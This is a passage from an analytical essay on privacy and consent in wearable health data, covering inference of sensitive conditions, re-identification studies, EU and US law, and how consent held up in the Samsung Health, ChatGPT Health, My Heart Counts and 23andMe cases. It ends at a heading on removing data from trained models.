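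Differential privacy can also make a model unfair, because limiting each person's influence makes it harder to learn a pattern that only a few people share. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness, and report that differential privacy can widen the gaps between groups. If few of the app's users have irregular cycles, a more private model might give those women worse predictions. The company should measure this before release and tell those women, or use a different method.

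### A private design for a harmful purpose

All these techniques reduce how much other people can learn about Petra, but they can serve almost any purpose. *RETRACE* (2026) describes a system that estimates drug cravings from wearable signals in people with opioid use disorder. It can run locally, taking about 15 milliseconds on a small, slow computer. Local processing benefits someone who wants a private warning before a relapse.

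An employer could require recovering workers to wear such a device and have it report each morning whether they were "fit" or "unfit". The device could collect only what it needed, keep the raw signals on the device, delete them within a day and encrypt the result. The company could train the model with federated learning and a low ε. A worker could still lose her job over an estimate of her cravings, because the employer would need only the word "unfit" to dismiss her. Whether employers may demand that report is a question about work and power, which better encryption cannot settle.

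## What can algorithms learn that the user never agreed to reveal?

Petra knows that her watch records her pulse and steps, but she may not know what software can work out from them. A model can infer a pregnancy or an illness from ordinary readings. Software can sometimes match an unnamed recording to a named person. Other people's data can reveal facts about Petra that she chose not to share. Published accuracy figures often overstate how well these methods would work outside a study. But a company can profit from its guesses, or harm people with them, even if they are often wrong.

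### Inferring health from a watch

Pistilli and Trevelin recount a well-known case in which an algorithm at the American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, then learned that she was pregnant. The case shows that harmless-looking data can reveal a pregnancy, but not how often the algorithm was wrong.

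Watches supply much richer data. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at Apple, trained a model on data from about 162,000 people in a research study. They used 27 measures, including steps, walking speed and resting heart rate, that Apple devices compute from raw sensor signals. The model turned each week of a person's measures into a list of numbers, and the researchers tested how well those numbers predicted 57 health-related facts about the person.

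The model detected pregnancy with an AUROC of 0.864, meaning it had an 86.4% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen week of pregnancy than to a randomly chosen week without one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Adding a second model that read the watch's optical pulse signal raised the AUROC to 0.921. The share of correct predictions could differ from 92%, because it also depends on how high a score counts as "pregnant" and how many users are pregnant. Respiratory infections were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.763.

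The reported results for depression are even better, but they may be inflated. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of wearables and found that the models correctly flagged 89% of cases with depression (sensitivity) and cleared 93% of those without (specificity). However, 11 of the 16 studies used the same public dataset of 55 people. Some also split the recordings into many more samples than there were people, in one case 2,483. If samples from one person end up in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the person rather than the depression.

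Stricter tests give weaker results. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* tested a model on students whose data was not used in training. It reports 64.2% accuracy for depression from activity, location, audio and sleep data, slightly less than the 68.5% from the students' earlier survey answers alone. In *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, the models relied heavily on differences between outpatients and students, so they may partly have learned to tell the two groups apart. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* followed people for a year and found that sensor data improved daily predictions for only some of them.

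### Why most of the people flagged may be healthy

Even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag healthy people if the condition is rare. In Erturk and colleagues' test group, 2.45% of people reported coronary heart disease or angina. Suppose that 2% of an app's 10,000 users have heart disease, and that a model detects it with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

- Of the 200 users with heart disease, the model flags 160 and misses 40.
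- Of the 9,800 users without it, the model wrongly flags 5%, or 490.
- The model therefore flags 650 people, of whom 160 have heart disease, or about 25%.

If 20% of users had the disease, 80% of those flagged would have it. Because this share depends on how common the condition is, there is another reason for caution about the depression studies. In the 55-person dataset, 23 people were depressed. At the pooled accuracy Liu and colleagues report, about 90% of people flagged in such a group would be depressed. If 5% of app users were depressed, about 40% of those flagged would be.

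*Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* makes the same point about screening whole populations, but uses a poor example. It cites the Apple Heart Study as a case of many false alarms for each true one, yet 84% of certain irregular-pulse alerts in that study were correct, which is about one false alarm for every five true ones. The figure was so high because it came from people the watch had already flagged once, who were much more likely to have the condition than wearers in general.

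A doctor can follow up a flag with a proper test, but an advertiser has no reason to. In the heart disease example, flagged users are about 12 times as likely to have the disease as users in general, so the list could be valuable to someone selling heart remedies even though three-quarters of the people on it don't have the disease. An insurer or employer who treated the flag as a diagnosis would do more harm than the advertiser.

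*Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 102 patients, caregivers, clinicians, developers and scholars about software that infers people's mental states from signals such as movement, speech and typing rhythm. Privacy was the most common concern, raised by 88 of the people interviewed, and 72 questioned whether the technology was trustworthy. Participants warned that software could misclassify people if it ignored context. For example, a week of long sleep and few steps might mean someone is depressed, has flu or is on holiday.

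### Matching an unnamed recording to a person

Researchers and companies often share de-identified data, without names. To re-identify Petra, someone usually needs a second recording with her name on it. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes how an employer might do this. The employer gets its workers' names, ages and activity data through a wellness programme. A health-care network then shares medical records that contain similar activity data but no names. If the employer can match the activity patterns, it learns who has which diagnosis.

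An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, which has a pattern that differs between people. In *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* (2025), Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues trained software on sets of three hospital ECGs, two from one patient and one from another. The software turned each ECG into 128 numbers, and training adjusted it until ECGs from the same patient gave similar numbers and ECGs from different patients did not. To find a patient in a dataset with the names removed, the software picks the ECG whose numbers are closest to those of an ECG known to be the patient's.

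*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) is the main review of studies that identify people from wearable data. The 72 studies it covers typically identified 86% to 100% of people, in some cases from a few seconds of data. But 68 of them had no more than 73 participants. The review also included only studies that demonstrated identification, so it can't show how often attempts fail.

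Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tried a more realistic test, in which the attacker does not know whether a given person is in the dataset at all. The main results vary a great deal with the size of the group and the information available:

| Study | Size of the group | What the software used | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
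| Walking study in the review by Chikwetu and colleagues | 30 people | 10 seconds of wrist movement | 100% |
| ECG clothing study in the same review | 33 people | 10 heartbeats | 96% |
| Na and colleagues | 4,720 adults | Activity and six demographic facts | 94.9% |
| Na and colleagues | 4,720 adults | Activity alone | 5.9% |
| Macierzanka and colleagues | 100 ECGs | One hospital ECG | 79.2% |
| Macierzanka and colleagues | 20,000 ECGs | One hospital ECG | 40.0% |
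| Wang and colleagues | About 110 people | Short stretches of ECG | 85%, counting strangers it correctly rejected |

Na and colleagues trained their software on activity from Monday to Wednesday and tested it on activity from Thursday and Friday. Using activity and six demographic facts (age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth), it identified 94.9% of the adults, but the demographic facts alone were enough to identify about 81%. With only age, sex and activity, it identified 32%. With activity alone, it still did nearly 300 times better than chance, so activity data is useful to someone who already knows a little about the person.

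### How much these tests overstate the risk

In most of these tests, the person is certain to be in the dataset, and the software only has to pick the right record. Someone searching for Petra in a public dataset usually would not know whether she was there. Wang and colleagues found that when a person was absent, their software matched that person to someone else's record 15.6% of the time.

Suppose an employer searches a public ECG dataset for 1,000 workers, of whom only ten are in it. At Wang and colleagues' error rates, the software would correctly match at most nine of those ten and wrongly match about 154 of the other 990. At most about 5% of its matches would be right. The real share may be even lower, because the researchers drew the attacker's data and the target data from the same collections. Matching a recording from a watch to one from a hospital machine would probably be harder.

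In *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) distinguish re-identification from "pseudo-reidentification", in which software finds a pattern unique to one person without identifying them. They think outsiders are unlikely to go on to attach a name, though they do not dismiss the risk. Hallaj and colleagues run an open health dataset, so they have an interest in this view. But the distinction is sound, and Chikwetu and colleagues, who worry more about sharing, also make it.

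However, an attacker could keep only the matches most likely to be correct. Macierzanka and colleagues' software could estimate the confidence of a match by checking whether it was clearly closer than the second best. In datasets of 1,000 ECGs, 29% of searches produced a high-confidence match, and 98.7% of those matches were correct. The patient was always in the dataset, so the test does not show how often the software would produce a high-confidence match for someone who was not. A published dataset may also stay available for decades while matching software improves.

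The risk to Petra therefore depends mostly on who is trying to identify her. A stranger with no other data about her will probably fail, but a company or employer that already holds named readings from many of the same people has a much better chance, particularly if the dataset includes demographic details.

AI-READI, Hallaj and colleagues' own diabetes study, tries to reduce the risk while keeping the data available to researchers. The public version omits sex, ethnicity and postcode. Anyone who wants it must verify their identity, promise not to re-identify participants and let the project publish their name and intended use. Each downloaded file also carries a watermark that can be traced to the person who downloaded it. These measures should deter researchers who have a reputation to lose, but they can't stop someone who obtains a leaked copy.

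### What a minority discloses about everyone else

Even if nobody ever links Petra's name to a dataset, other people's openness can expose her. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". Applied to a health app, their argument runs as follows:

1. Some users tell the company a sensitive fact, such as that they are pregnant.
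2. The fact tends to go with ordinary data, such as changes in pulse and steps, so a model can learn the pattern.
3. The company also holds ordinary data about users who kept the sensitive fact to themselves.
4. Those users are similar enough to the ones who disclosed it for the pattern to apply to them.
5. The company can therefore predict the sensitive fact about people who never agreed to reveal it.

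Erturk and colleagues' pregnancy results are good evidence that a model can learn such a pattern from willing participants' disclosures. The pattern may not apply equally well to everyone else. Their participants were American owners of Apple devices, 62% of them men and 79% white, and the researchers cannot say how well the model would work on data from other devices. But a less reliable prediction gives little protection to a user who refused to disclose her pregnancy.

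Petra is safer if the app keeps her pulse and step data on her phone. But if the app requires her to upload the data, she can protect herself only by giving up the app.

Petra cannot keep a pregnancy secret just by declining to report it, but consent could still give her some protection, because learning a pattern from volunteers and applying it to her are separate acts. Medicine depends on learning such patterns. A study linking smoking to cancer lets an insurer predict a higher cancer risk for every smoker, including those who refused to take part, and few people would ban the study for that reason. The law could instead require the company to get Petra's consent before it runs a pregnancy model on her data. That would restore some control, although she would have to exercise it through another consent screen.

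A woman who volunteers her pregnancy data helps build a tool that can be used on other people, and she has no authority to consent for them. O'Dea and colleagues warn that breaches of phone and watch data can also expose groups who share the participants' characteristics to stigma, profiling and discrimination.

### Relatives and bystanders

One person's genetic data can reveal facts about their relatives. If a DNA test shows that Petra's sister inherited a BRCA1 variant that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, Petra's own chance of carrying it is about 50%, compared with well under 1% in the general population. Her sister can consent to the test and to sharing the result, but the result also reveals information about Petra.

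Relatives' DNA can also make someone identifiable. Erlich and colleagues (2018) searched a database of 1.28 million people's DNA and estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Investigators can then use family trees and details such as age and location to narrow the search to one person. In 2023, hackers got into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe and used a feature for finding relatives to take information about 6.9 million people, who had agreed to share it only with relatives.

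A bystander may not know that a device is collecting data. A sleep app that listens for snoring can record Petra's partner talking, coughing or snoring beside her. If she logs when they have sex, the app holds information about the partner's sex life too. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities may cover Petra's own use, but it does not protect a company that uploads the recordings for its own purposes. Some US states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it.

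A consent screen cannot solve this, because the partner never sees it. The app could instead analyse the sound on the phone, store only the number of snores and delete the recording by morning. The app would still count some of the partner's snores as Petra's, but it would not keep recordings of conversations.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data-protection law focuses too much on the data companies collect and too little on the conclusions they draw from it. They propose a right covering high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy, damage a person's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions.

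Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference or a decision based on it. If an insurer wanted to infer heart disease from Petra's steps, it would have to show that its model worked for people like her and that steps were an acceptable basis for pricing insurance. A model that was wrong about three-quarters of the people it flagged would probably fail the reliability test, and even an accurate model could be rejected if using steps to price insurance was unacceptable.

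The proposal's main advantage is that Petra would not have to foresee every inference when she set up her watch, because the company would have to defend each one when it wanted to make it. It would also cover people who never disclosed what the company predicted about them.

But regulators and courts would have to decide much of what "reasonable" means, and companies would resist revealing their methods. Petra also can't challenge an inference she doesn't know about. If an advertising firm secretly lists her as possibly pregnant, she sees only the ads. The proposal would therefore work best if a regulator could inspect the justifications without waiting for a complaint.

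For clinics, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy, a "personalized road map". The patient and clinician would decide in advance what to monitor, which results should prompt action, and what to do if the software's conclusion conflicts with the patient's account. An app without clinicians could at least let Petra mark an inference as wrong and stop the company from using it.

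### How the law treats inferred health data

The right Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed is not part of EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the existing rules broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the GDPR's special protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a spouse's name that implies someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that a customer's online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and may be for someone else.

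If Petra's company uses her steps and pulse in Lisbon to predict a pregnancy, the prediction is almost certainly health data, even if it is wrong. The company will normally need her explicit consent to make it. The rules are less clear for a step count that could reveal an illness but that nobody has analysed for that purpose. If every such record counted as health data, the stricter rules would cover much of ordinary life.

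The court has also moved partway towards a right to contest inferences. In 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people can demand a meaningful explanation of how an automated decision system used their data. A health score that largely decided whether Petra got insurance might fall under the same rules, but an inference used only to choose her advertisements probably would not.

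EU law protects de-identified data unless they are anonymous. When a code replaces the name, the data remain personal data for an organisation that can link the code to a person. But the court held in September 2025 that they may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to make that link. The studies of ECGs and movement complicate this test, because a recipient without the code's key might still identify someone from the signal. IAPP's *The digital body* points out that sensor data are hard to anonymise, yet data that count as anonymous are unregulated.

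In the United States, hospitals can de-identify records under HIPAA in two ways. They can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, or an expert can certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. The list explicitly includes fingerprints and voiceprints, but not ECGs or walking patterns. Its last entry covers any other unique identifying characteristic, but Hallaj and colleagues report that ECGs do not currently count as identifying. HIPAA does not restrict the use of de-identified records.

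HIPAA rarely applies to an app's inferences, so a user's protection depends more on the state where they live. Washington's My Health My Data Act expressly covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. If a shop there predicts a pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and cotton balls, the prediction is consumer health data. In California, the attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask a company for the inferences it has made about them, although the company generally does not need permission to make those inferences.

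The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 counts relatives' test results and family medical history as a person's own genetic information, and generally bars health insurers and employers from using it against that person. The law does not cover life or disability insurance, so a life insurer could still ask an applicant about her sister's BRCA1 result unless state law forbids it.

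## Does consent still hold when the purpose, the terms or the owner changes?

Petra consented to one company using her data for the purposes it named and under the terms it showed her, but the purposes, the terms and the company's owner can all change later. Under EU law, a company that wants to use her health data for something new must normally ask her again. US companies have more freedom to rewrite their terms, though regulators object when a company applies weaker terms to data it collected under stronger promises. In four recent cases, the use, terms or owner of people's data changed, and only one of the organisations asked everyone affected to agree.

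### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Article 5 of the GDPR lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under this rule, called purpose limitation, Petra's company cannot collect her pulse data for a sleep score and then sell it to an insurer.

The rule protects a user more when the company describes its purposes narrowly, as in "to compute your sleep score", which rules out most other uses. A phrase like "to improve our services" rules out very little. In the manual for its 2015 Galaxy S6 phone, Samsung said that its health app collected data only to provide the service the user had requested, and that this included using data "to develop and provide better services". A company could try to argue that those words cover AI training. European regulators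 consider such phrases too vague unless the company adds detail.

A new purpose is not automatically incompatible with the old one. If a company has neither consent nor a specific law to support the new use, Article 6(4) lists five factors it must consider. Suppose Petra's company already holds her pulse records and has two ideas for them:

| Factor | Finding out why her sleep score is wrong on some nights | Training a fertility model to license to insurers |
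|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close | Weak |
| Context in which it collected the data | She would probably expect this | She would probably be surprised |
| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data, which the model uses to infer something more sensitive |
| Possible consequences for her | A better score | Higher premiums |
| Safeguards | Engineers see coded records without names | Codes do not help her if an insurer applies the model to her |

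The GDPR does not say how much weight each factor has, so close cases require judgement. These two cases are easy because correcting the score is arguably part of the original purpose, and the fertility model would almost certainly fail.

Even if a new use of health data passes the compatibility test, it still needs an Article 9 exception, usually explicit consent. The test therefore matters more for ordinary data, such as Petra's email address or the app's crash log.

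The GDPR presumes that scientific research with suitable safeguards is compatible with whatever purpose the data was originally collected for. Privately funded research can qualify, which gives companies a reason to describe product development as research. But a company relying on this presumption still needs an Article 9 exception to process health data, and it must tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it.

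### Changing the terms in the United States

US federal law has no general rule limiting data to the purpose for which it was collected, but the FTC may treat a company's conduct as unfair or deceptive if it applies materially weaker privacy terms to data it already holds without people expressly agreeing. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against 1Health.io, a DNA-testing company formerly called Vitagene. It alleged that the company changed its privacy policy in 2020 to allow data sharing with more kinds of business, including supermarket chains and supplement makers, and applied the new policy to existing customers without notifying them. The company paid $75,000 to settle the case, which also covered security failures. In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms to allow training on users' data.

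Washington's My Health My Data Act is stricter. Before a company uses consumer health data for a purpose missing from its privacy policy, it must disclose the purpose and get the consumer's consent.

### Samsung Health asks to train on old records

In July 2026, Samsung asked some users of Samsung Health, the app that stores data from its watches and phones, to let it use their health data for "AI Training and Modelling". *Samsung will kill your health data if you don't consent* (Simons, 2026) reports that the request covered measurements such as steps and sleep, as well as medication, medical records and menstrual cycles. The terms also allowed human reviewers to look at the data. Shaik (2026) reported that consent covered data already on Samsung's servers as well as new data. A user like Petra would therefore have been deciding about years of records she had uploaded for other reasons.

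Samsung was right to ask a separate question instead of relying on a phrase like "better services". According to Shaik, people who declined simply kept their data out of training. But when people agreed and later tried to withdraw, Samsung warned them that they could no longer sync data with their Samsung account and that "your health data will be deleted" unless the law required Samsung to keep it.

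Samsung soon corrected this. *Samsung clarifies what happens to your data* (Mishra, 2026) describes a new notice in the app explaining that Samsung collects the training data separately and that withdrawing consent deletes only that copy. Mishra also tested the app and found that syncing still worked after withdrawal. In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Samsung Health won’t delete all of your data if you opt out*, the company said that the consent was optional and that users would keep their existing records, and promised to improve the wording of the warning.

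The correction came within days, but the original warning could still have affected people's consent. Someone who read it, feared losing five years of records and left the switch on did not freely choose to stay, even though the threat was false. The corrected wording helps only the people who see it, so Samsung could identify users who opened the old warning and then kept their consent in place, and ask them again.

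Users also lack some of the facts they would need. TechRepublic's *Samsung Says Health AI Opt-Out Will Not Delete User Records* (2026) reports that Samsung had not published a full list of affected regions, explained whether human reviewers can tell whose data they are seeing, or said how long it keeps the training copy. Even if that copy is deleted, it is unclear what happens to a model already trained on it.

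### OpenAI changes a promise about health conversations

Unlike Samsung, which asked for a new permission, OpenAI changed what an existing permission covered. In January 2026, it first offered ChatGPT Health, a separate area of its chatbot for health questions, to a small group of users. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations there and said that health information would never flow back into a user's other chats.

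The separate area did not last. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it. In July, OpenAI let US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT as a whole, so that the chatbot could take a food allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant. The terms then changed again:

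| Date in 2026 | Training OpenAI's models | ChatGPT's access to connected data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | None on conversations in the Health area | Only within the Health area |
| 23 July | None on connected data or conversations that use them, whatever the user's setting | In any chat, but by default ChatGPT asks first |
| September | Same promise | For new connections, the default becomes "Allow low-risk actions" |
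| Late November | None on synced data, but the user's general setting decides for conversations that refer to them | The default is "Allow low-risk actions" |

The November terms appear in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, and its help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The distinction between synced data and conversations is narrower than it sounds. If Petra connects her records and asks why she sleeps badly before her period, ChatGPT might reply with her average pulse, her cycle dates and the name of a drug she takes. OpenAI promises not to train on the synced records themselves, but it may train on the conversation that repeats them. The notice also covers "content derived from" the connected data.

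The effect on an existing user depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on unless the user turns it off, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). In July, a user could reasonably have left it on because OpenAI had told her that it did not affect conversations that used her records. By late November, the same setting allowed training on those conversations, so the effect of her earlier choice had changed without any action on her part.

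It is unclear how OpenAI told existing users. In the notice, it says only that it "may" send an email or notification about material changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October mention new health summaries but no change to training. Neither the notice nor the help page explains whether the new rule covers conversations from the months when OpenAI had ruled out training on them. If it does, this is the kind of retroactive change the FTC has objected to. OpenAI could avoid the problem by applying the rule only to later conversations, or by asking each user about the older ones.

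The new default for access raises a similar but smaller question. Users can choose "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" or "Allow all actions". Since "Allow read actions" is a separate, apparently stricter option, the default probably lets ChatGPT consult the records without asking each time. In an earlier version of the help page, OpenAI limited this default to new connections from September. The November version omits that limit, but this does not show that OpenAI changed the settings of people who had connected earlier.

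Leaving the training setting unchanged is not a decision about health data, even though OpenAI lets users turn it off, still promises not to use synced data to target advertisements, and gives a plausible reason for the change, which is to make ChatGPT better at answering health questions. In the EU, where OpenAI does not offer the feature, leaving the setting unchanged could hardly count as explicit consent. In Washington State, whose health-data law OpenAI cites in the notice, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a user there could argue that the company needed to ask.

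Privacy advocates had predicted something like this when the Health area opened. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quoted its lawyer Sara Geoghegan as saying that ChatGPT was "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and could change its terms at any time. Her claim was too sweeping, given the FTC's powers and Washington's law, but it was a fair warning that a promise made at launch may last only a few months. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the separation between health data and other chats had to be "airtight". OpenAI removed that separation for new connections in July, though chats from the original Health area remain in a project with its own separate memory.

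### My Heart Counts and a use nobody could name in 2015

A new use may also fall within what people originally agreed to, even if they could not have foreseen it. In March 2015, Stanford University launched My Heart Counts, a heart health study and one of the first ResearchKit apps. Participants agreed on their phones to share data such as steps, heart rate and sleep, and could choose which measures to include. They also chose whether to share their de-identified data only with Stanford ("narrow" sharing) or with qualified researchers worldwide ("broad" sharing).

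In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released the study's data for building foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The release covers only the 11,894 of the study's 16,993 users (70%) who had permitted broad sharing. It contains over 67 million hours of phone and watch recordings, along with answers to questions about health, mood and diet.

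Participants chose who could use their data, and the release respects that choice. The choice did not specify methods, and no consent form in 2015 could have described today's wearable foundation models. Whether the consent covers these models depends on how one describes the use. Qualified researchers are still studying health with the data, as they were in 2015, but many participants would probably have been surprised to learn that their data would help build a general model of human behaviour. Because the purpose is still health research, there is a fairly strong case that the original consent is sufficient.

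The conditions for access make it stronger. Researchers must register individually and accept an agreement that forbids them to use the data commercially, pass it on or try to identify participants. They may train generative AI on the data only if nobody can obtain or recreate it from the model. Schuetz and colleagues also removed postcodes, merged some categories of race and skin type, and shifted each person's dates by a random number of whole weeks. The shift makes it harder to match someone's record to a known event, such as a hospital admission, while keeping weekdays distinct from weekends.

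Researchers accept these conditions with a click, so Stanford depends largely on them keeping their word. Participants who were told about "qualified researchers" may have expected more vetting. The ban on commercial use applies to the data, but Schuetz and colleagues have also published trained models, and what a company may do with those depends on the models' licences.

Stanford plans to keep the data of the 5,099 people who chose narrow sharing private and use it to test other teams' models in future competitions. This fits the wording of their choice, because the data need not leave the university. But some of them may have chosen narrow sharing because they did not want their data to serve outsiders' projects at all. Stanford could send them a short message explaining the plan, with an easy way to decline, so that anyone who reads it can decide whether to allow this use.

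If Stanford had asked everyone for fresh consent and treated silence as refusal, it would probably have lost most of the dataset, including data from people who would gladly have agreed. About half the participants in the released dataset contributed less than a week of data, and many had presumably stopped using the app years earlier. Informing participants without asking for new consent would have put much less data at risk. The paper's account of data access sets out rules for researchers but does not mention notifying participants.

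### 23andMe sells its customers' data along with the company

When the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, control of its customers' data was for sale, although the uses of the data stayed broadly the same. All of its roughly 15 million customers had accepted its terms and privacy statement, and about 80% had also agreed, in a separate consent document, to let it use their data for research. The privacy statement said that the company might transfer personal information in a bankruptcy or sale, and that the statement would still apply to the information afterwards.

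Regeneron, a drug company, first won the auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit organisation led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million. More than two dozen states argued in court that 23andMe could not sell genetic data without each customer's express consent. The bankruptcy court appointed an independent ombudsman to examine the privacy risks and approved the sale to TTAM in June 2025. The sale closed in July.

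The court did not require fresh consent, so existing agreements moved to the new owner unless customers acted. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, honour requests to delete data or leave research, email customers before the sale closed, and restrict later transfers of the data. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data, so clearly many people cared who held it. The rest may have been content with the sale, or may have missed the news or forgotten an account they opened ten years earlier.

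The best argument for the court's approach is that the promises customers had accepted still applied, including the right to leave. If 23andMe had needed new consent from 15 million customers, most would probably never have replied, and the company's creditors would have lost much of what they hoped to recover. But those promises depend on the organisation that has to keep them. A customer might trust a small testing company with her DNA but not a drug company, even under identical terms. She had technically accepted that risk, but in a clause of the privacy statement that few customers are likely to have read.

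In the EU, the effect of a sale on consent would depend on what the buyer acquires. If it buys the company's shares, the same legal entity stays in charge of the data, but if it buys only the database, it becomes a new controller. People who gave explicit consent to the old company have not given it to the new one, so for genetic or health data, the buyer would probably have to ask them for consent again.

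Clauses like 23andMe's are common. In its health notice, OpenAI also reserves the right to disclose personal data "in connection with a business transaction". Someone who connects her medical records to a chatbot therefore also accepts some risk from its future owners.

### When to ask again and when to inform

The four cases differ in how far the change departed from what people had accepted, and in how they could learn about it:

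| Case | What people had accepted | What changed | How they could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Health | Use of their data to run the app | Use in AI training, including of old records | A request in the app, with a misleading warning on withdrawal |
| Health in ChatGPT | No training on conversations that use connected records | Training on them if a general setting is on | An updated notice and help page, and possibly a message |
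| My Heart Counts | Research by Stanford or by qualified researchers worldwide | Release for building foundation models | The published paper and dataset |
| 23andMe | A DNA service and, for most customers, research | The owner | News coverage and an email, with time to delete |

An organisation should ask for fresh consent when it wants a use that people could refuse while keeping the service, as in Samsung's request, or when it withdraws a promise they may have relied on, as in OpenAI's change. It should also ask before giving identifiable health data to a new kind of recipient, such as an insurer. In each case, people who accepted the original arrangement might sensibly reject the new one, and nothing they have done so far shows whether they would.

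Notice is enough when a change stays within a choice people have already made and keeps their protections intact. The My Heart Counts release to researchers meets both conditions, as would a move to a new storage contractor under the same rules or a change that only reduces what a company collects. People should get the notice before the change, along with a simple way to leave.

Whether a change of owner requires new consent depends on the buyer. If the buyer is in a similar business and accepts the same limits on data use, early notice and an easy way to delete data may be enough. If an advertising company buys a period tracker, users face different risks even if the privacy policy stays the same, so the company should ask for their consent again.

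People seem to care about AI training in particular. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,514 Reddit posts that raised security, privacy or trust concerns about healthcare AI. About 13% were mainly about model training, compared with 0.4% about sharing data with third parties. This is weak evidence, because many of the posts came from people who work in health care, and the model-training category includes worries about how well developers build and test their models.

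Asking about every small revision would bring back consent fatigue. A company can avoid much of this by recording which terms applied when it collected each piece of data. Suppose Petra's company promised in 2025 not to train on her records and wants to start in 2027, so it asks her once. If she agrees to training on new data only, the company leaves her 2025 and 2026 records out of the training set. If she never answers, it keeps computing her sleep score under the old terms and leaves out all her records. The company gets less data, but it does not have to treat her silence as a decision.

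## Can people withdraw their data after a model has been trained on them?

People can usually get a company to stop collecting their data and delete the records it holds. Removing their data from a trained model is much harder. The company can retrain the model without those records, but this is expensive unless it planned for deletions from the start. With cheaper methods, it is hard to check that the data is gone, and researchers have recovered information that these methods were supposed to remove. EU law may require removal if the model still holds personal data, and US regulators have made a few companies destroy whole models.

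### Four meanings of "withdraw"

Suppose that Petra agreed to model training in 2025 and now taps "withdraw consent". The company could respond in four ways:

| What the company does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops collecting data | Her watch uploads no new readings | Everything she has already uploaded |
| Deletes her stored records | The company no longer holds her nights and cycle dates | Copies held by others, and trained models |
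| Keeps her records out of future training | Later models do not learn from them | Models it has already trained |
| Removes her influence from existing models | The models behave as if she had never taken part | Copies of the old models outside its control |

A company can do any of these without the others. If Petra likes her sleep score, she may want the company to keep her records but stop training on them. Someone who deletes the app after a miscarriage may want all four. The company should therefore tell people which of these the button does. Withdrawal from the databank that O'Dea and colleagues plan would not affect models that have already been trained, and Samsung's terms don't specify whether withdrawal affects them.

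### Why a person's influence is hard to remove

Removing one person's data from a simple statistic is easy. If 100 users have an average resting pulse of 62 and Petra's is 72, the company can subtract 72 from the total of 6,200 and divide by 99 to get the other users' average, 61.9.

A neural network has no such formula. Training adjusts its parameters in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. If Petra's records changed the parameters at step 500, every later step, including those that used other people's data, started from slightly different parameters. The company can't find her contribution in the finished parameters and subtract it.

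Pistilli and Trevelin call this part of a "temporality problem", because people consent at one moment but their data keep affecting the model. They add that companies often build on models whose training data they have never seen, so they cannot tell whose consent to check.

Almost every training record has some influence on a model, but the model may memorise only a few, meaning that it retains details of them that someone can extract. If Petra's data moved an average by a tenth of a beat, nobody can learn her pulse from that average. But she has a privacy problem if the model completes her medical history when someone types its first few lines, even after the company deletes the original.

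### Two tests for memorisation

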